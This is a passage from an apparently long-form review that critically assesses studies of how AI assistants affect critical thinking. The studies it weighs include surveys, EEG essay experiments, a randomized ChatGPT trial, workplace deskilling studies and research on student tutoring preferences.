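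Their measurements concern the software, which correctly judged whether one statement followed from the other in 87% of 100 pairs. Accuracy matters in a Socratic tool because a writer asked about a nonexistent flaw may spend several minutes looking for it, whereas a wrong explanation is easier to dismiss.

Only seven people tried the tool, three with the marked flaws and four with the chatbot. One of the four said the chatbot "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me". Another complained about a question that the essay's next sentences already answered. The researchers didn't compare the quality of the essays, so we don't know whether the questions improved anyone's reasoning.

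von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, describe how about a dozen people responded to each of two tools. (A *provocation* here is a question or challenge meant to make the user think.) ArtBot discusses paintings, and might ask whether someone's interpretation changes if they know that the artist was working during a revolution. Privy helps people who build AI products look for privacy risks, and phrases its suggested remedies as questions. The researchers believe that such specific questions work better than a generic "Why?", but they call this speculation, and they didn't compare the two.

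Their observations still help identify who would object. People often paused to consider their own view, and some were mildly frustrated because they had expected an authoritative answer. Experts sometimes found the questions condescending. Some novices treated the tool as an expert, which could defeat the purpose of asking, since people can easily read a question from an apparent authority as a hint about the right answer.

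### ChatGPT with and without training in reasoning

Critics would have less reason to worry about judgement if people kept reasoning carefully while using an ordinary assistant. Mariani, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance. They randomly assigned students to receive access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), training in causal reasoning, both, or neither, and then gave them a real merchandising problem. With this design, they could test whether access to ChatGPT changes the effect of the training.

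OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of students' work, while the training broadened their thinking. Bocconi University, where several of the researchers work, adds that trained students continued to use causal reasoning when they had ChatGPT, and that combining the two strengthened some aspects of that reasoning. So ChatGPT didn't simply replace what the students had just learned, contrary to a strong version of the critics' third step.

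OpenAI's economic research team collaborated on the study, and one author worked on it as a paid contractor for the company. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, though the random assignment and large sample make the basic comparison hard to dismiss.

The half of the students who worked without ChatGPT were the comparison group. The reported gains are in work the other students did while they had access to it, so they show better performance but are not evidence of learning. The evaluators also used standard, well-defined criteria, which a language model is probably good at meeting and which may reward coherence more than originality.

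The assistant in this study did not ask students questions. Whatever led the trained students to think about causes came from their earlier training. A university can give that training to a thousand first-year students, but most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister won't have had it.

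## Surveys, brain recordings and workplace observation

Most of the experiments on AI and thinking lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks. Critics also worry about the effects of years of everyday use, and they often cite surveys, brain recordings and workplace records. These are usually closer to ordinary life than laboratory tasks, but most make it harder to tell whether AI caused the result.

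### A critical-thinking score without a test

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores. In the published questionnaire, people answer the eight critical-thinking questions by rating themselves, for example on how often they compare several sources or how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Someone who is bad at spotting fake news but confident they can would score well on that question. Gerlich says the questionnaire drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, but in that test people evaluate arguments and draw conclusions.

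Four of the eight questions are about how people treat information from AI tools. A frequent user who has learned which requests an AI handles well may check its answers less often, and so score lower without reasoning any worse.

Gerlich recruited people through social media, and 48% of them had doctorates, so they weren't typical of the country. The youngest group used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking, but the published regression adjusts for education and not for age. In the same regression, relying on AI for decisions was associated with *higher* critical-thinking scores, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion.

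The published figures are also inconsistent. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, so AI use would account for either 24% or 46% of the variation in scores. The table that should compare critical thinking across levels of AI use has no row for AI use. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a different table, which had duplicated this one, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected.

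The survey is reasonable evidence that people who report using AI a lot also report less checking and reflection, but it can't show how they would do on a reasoning test. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that few studies combine people's everyday AI habits with an objective measure of unaided reasoning.

### Other explanations for the same correlation

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, gave a more careful questionnaire to 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. They analysed the answers with a structural model, in which researchers draw arrows between concepts and a program estimates the strength of each arrow. They drew arrows from trust in AI to routine use, and from routine use to three habits of thought. The estimates for routine use were −0.66 for reflection, −0.41 for critical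 thinking and −0.21 for the need to understand things. The first figure means that a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to report reflection 0.66 standard deviations below average.

The researchers choose an arrow's direction, and the program estimates only its strength. With only two variables, the standardised estimate is their correlation, which is the same whichever way the arrow points. The answers therefore fit either the idea that AI use makes students reflect less or *reverse causation*, in which students who don't like reflecting hand more of their work to AI. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey shows associations and not causes. They also suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which AI use weakens habits of thought and weaker habits lead to more AI use, but their data could look much the same if weaker habits led to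 more AI use and AI use did not weaken habits.

Another possible explanation is *shared-method bias*, which can arise when both measures come from the same questionnaire. A student who wants to seem conscientious may understate their AI use and overstate their reflection. If this tendency accounted for 20% of the variation in both sets of answers, it would produce a correlation of −0.2 even if AI use and reflection were unrelated. To produce Gerlich's correlation of −0.49 on its own, it would have to account for about half, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

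Choudhuri and colleagues checked for this bias and found that a single underlying factor explained about 27% of the variation in the answers, well under the usual limit of 50%. One bias therefore probably didn't dominate the answers, but a bias as large as the one in the example could pass the check. Their paper also appears to have printing errors. The interval for the need to understand runs from 0.09 to 0.34, although the estimate is negative, and the interval for trust's indirect effect on reflection doesn't contain the estimate.

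Surveys that measure how much people use AI also combine very different kinds of use. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 SD. The gains were still there a week later, and were larger for students who had the AI explain concepts than for those who had it write for them. Of two students who both say they "always" use AI, one could therefore be getting better at unaided work while the other gets worse.

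### Less effort at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 real examples of AI use at work from 319 people who used it there at least weekly. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants. People said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They also reported that AI reduced the effort of most kinds of thinking. The share of relevant examples in which they reported less effort ranged from 55% for evaluating information to 79% for understanding and organising it.

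Less effort doesn't necessarily mean less thinking. Lee and colleagues note that people may have done the same thinking with more support, handed some of it to the AI, or done less of it. Some people also confused an easier task with less critical thinking. Often the work had only changed. A nurse who had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for diabetic patients checked it against her hospital's guidelines, and a lawyer spent time verifying laws because the AI tended to make things up.

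In the survey's best-known finding, each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds that someone reported thinking critically about the task. For someone with a 60% chance of doing so, an extra point of confidence in the AI would lower that chance to about 43%, while an extra point of confidence in their own ability would raise it to about 66%.

This could mean that confidence in AI makes people careless, or that people are confident when a task is easy and so have less reason to check. Fifty-five of the 319 mentioned tasks they considered trivial. Never checking the AI could also keep people confident in it, because they wouldn't see its mistakes. People's general trust in AI had no clear relationship with whether they reported thinking critically, which suggests that the particular task matters more than their overall attitude.

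A question from the assistant wouldn't remove some people's reasons for not thinking. One sales representative had to reach a daily quota or risk being fired, and used AI to save time. An assistant that asked this person to reflect would probably only slow them down.

### An essay study with brain recordings

Brain recordings avoid the problems of self-report but have others. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity through sensors on people's scalps while they wrote essays. In each of three sessions, 18 people wrote with a language model, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. Connectivity, a measure of how signals from different places on the scalp relate to each other, was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the group with the language model. People who used the language model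 also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

Unsurprisingly, people do less mental work when software writes their sentences, and this doesn't show that they have lost any ability. The fourth session is more relevant because people who had used the language model wrote without it, and people who had used no tools wrote with it. The former AI users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were still less engaged. But only 18 people took part in this session, across both groups. The former AI users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the other group had already done so three times, so even a real difference might come from less practice rather than lost ability.

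In a published critique, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a strict standard, but by the same method the more usual 80% would still take about 100. They also make several more specific criticisms:

- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data and didn't explain clearly how they corrected for chance findings.
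- They counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of these doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall.
- The fourth session reused essay topics, so familiarity could have affected the results.
- The results section and the discussion give opposite accounts of which group quoted its essays more accurately in that session.

Stanković and colleagues also doubt that quoting a sentence is a good test of learning, since a person can understand an argument without remembering its wording. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those with no tools, so using an outside tool didn't by itself seem to make quoting harder. The more likely reason the search engine users could quote their essays is that they still wrote their own sentences.

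Chow reported in *Time* that Kosmyna released the findings before peer review because she thought the concerns were urgent. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* soon included warnings from other scientists against reading too much into such a small experiment. The study is some evidence that people engage less with an essay while AI helps to write it, but very weak evidence of a lasting effect on the brain.

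### Doctors, support agents and lawyers without their AI

Researchers can measure skill more directly in a hospital than with an EEG. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors had begun to use AI that detects possible growths during the examination. Riva and colleagues report that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using the AI, and in 22.4% of those they later performed without it.

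With 795 colonoscopies in the first group and 648 in the second, the margin of error around the six-point drop runs from roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result also matters because these doctors already had the skill, whereas most of the experiments with AI measured the effects of missed practice.

However, the study compared different patients before and after AI was introduced, and doctors weren't randomly assigned to use it. If the later patients were younger or healthier, they would have had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors might also have had more patients to see, or have saved the AI for the examinations where they expected to find something. Riva and colleagues conclude that the design can't establish that AI caused the drop. A stronger study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen hospitals and compare how all the doctors perform without it.

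Even if the AI did cause the drop, it was a system that marked possible growths, not a chatbot that could ask questions. The study supports the general idea that experts can lose a skill they stop practising, but it isn't evidence about approval training or about asking questions.

Other workplace studies are more encouraging. Riva and colleagues describe a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, who then resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Agents kept part of this gain during outages, when the assistant was unavailable. The developers had trained it on text from the best agents, so the others may have learned good replies by reading its suggestions, much as beginners learn from worked examples.

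Skill doesn't always transfer this way. Riva and colleagues also describe a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. But on a later task without AI, the gains were mostly among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed none on average.

### A ten-year record of studying

Following people over time helps separate causes from effects. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, summarises a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily answer, and did worse when they later answered questions about the material under supervision.

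This is better evidence than a survey, because the program recorded what students did and the supervised questions tested what they remembered. Study time fell on problems that AI could answer, which makes ChatGPT a plausible cause. But students weren't randomly given access to ChatGPT, and other things changed over those ten years, including the pandemic's disruption of schooling. If study time didn't fall on problems that AI couldn't answer, a general loss of effort would be much less likely to explain the decline.

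There is less long-term evidence about thinking at work. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) still describes AI's effect on workers' critical thinking as an open question, with results that depend on how people use AI.

### What students say they want

If people simply preferred answers, students should say so when asked. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 students at three secondary schools in China about what an AI tutor should do when they get stuck on a maths problem.

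| Preferred help when stuck | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Hints, so they can continue thinking | 65.6% |
| More time to think | 17.5% |
| A question about what they don't understand | 13.9% |
| The correct answer | 3.0% |

Over half of the students also said, in their own words, that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. About half wanted a tutor that detected when they were stuck and began with small hints, while 24% wanted help only when they asked for it.

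The low score for questions may not apply to Socratic ones, because the survey option is closer to a clarifying question, and a stuck student often can't say what they don't understand. A good hint can also be a question, such as "What happens to the margin of error if you double the sample?" The wording may also have raised the score for hints, since "so I can continue thinking" makes that option sound like the right choice.

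People behave differently when answers are available. In Liu and colleagues' repeat experiment on fractions, 61% of participants who had AI said they used it mainly to get answers. Khanmigo offered the kind of hints most of the Chinese students wanted, but students in Tennessee used it in only 17% of sessions where they made a mistake.

The adults in the fractions experiment, unlike the Chinese students, had no exam to prepare for, so the contrast doesn't prove that the students would take the answers too. The students heard about the survey through their teachers, and although it was anonymous, some may have given the answer a teacher would like. They were also describing an ideal tutor, and someone can sincerely want a tutor that gives hints and still ask ChatGPT for the answers when homework is due the next morning. A developer who asked students in advance how they wanted to be helped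 could therefore build a very different assistant from one who trained it on what they clicked while doing homework.
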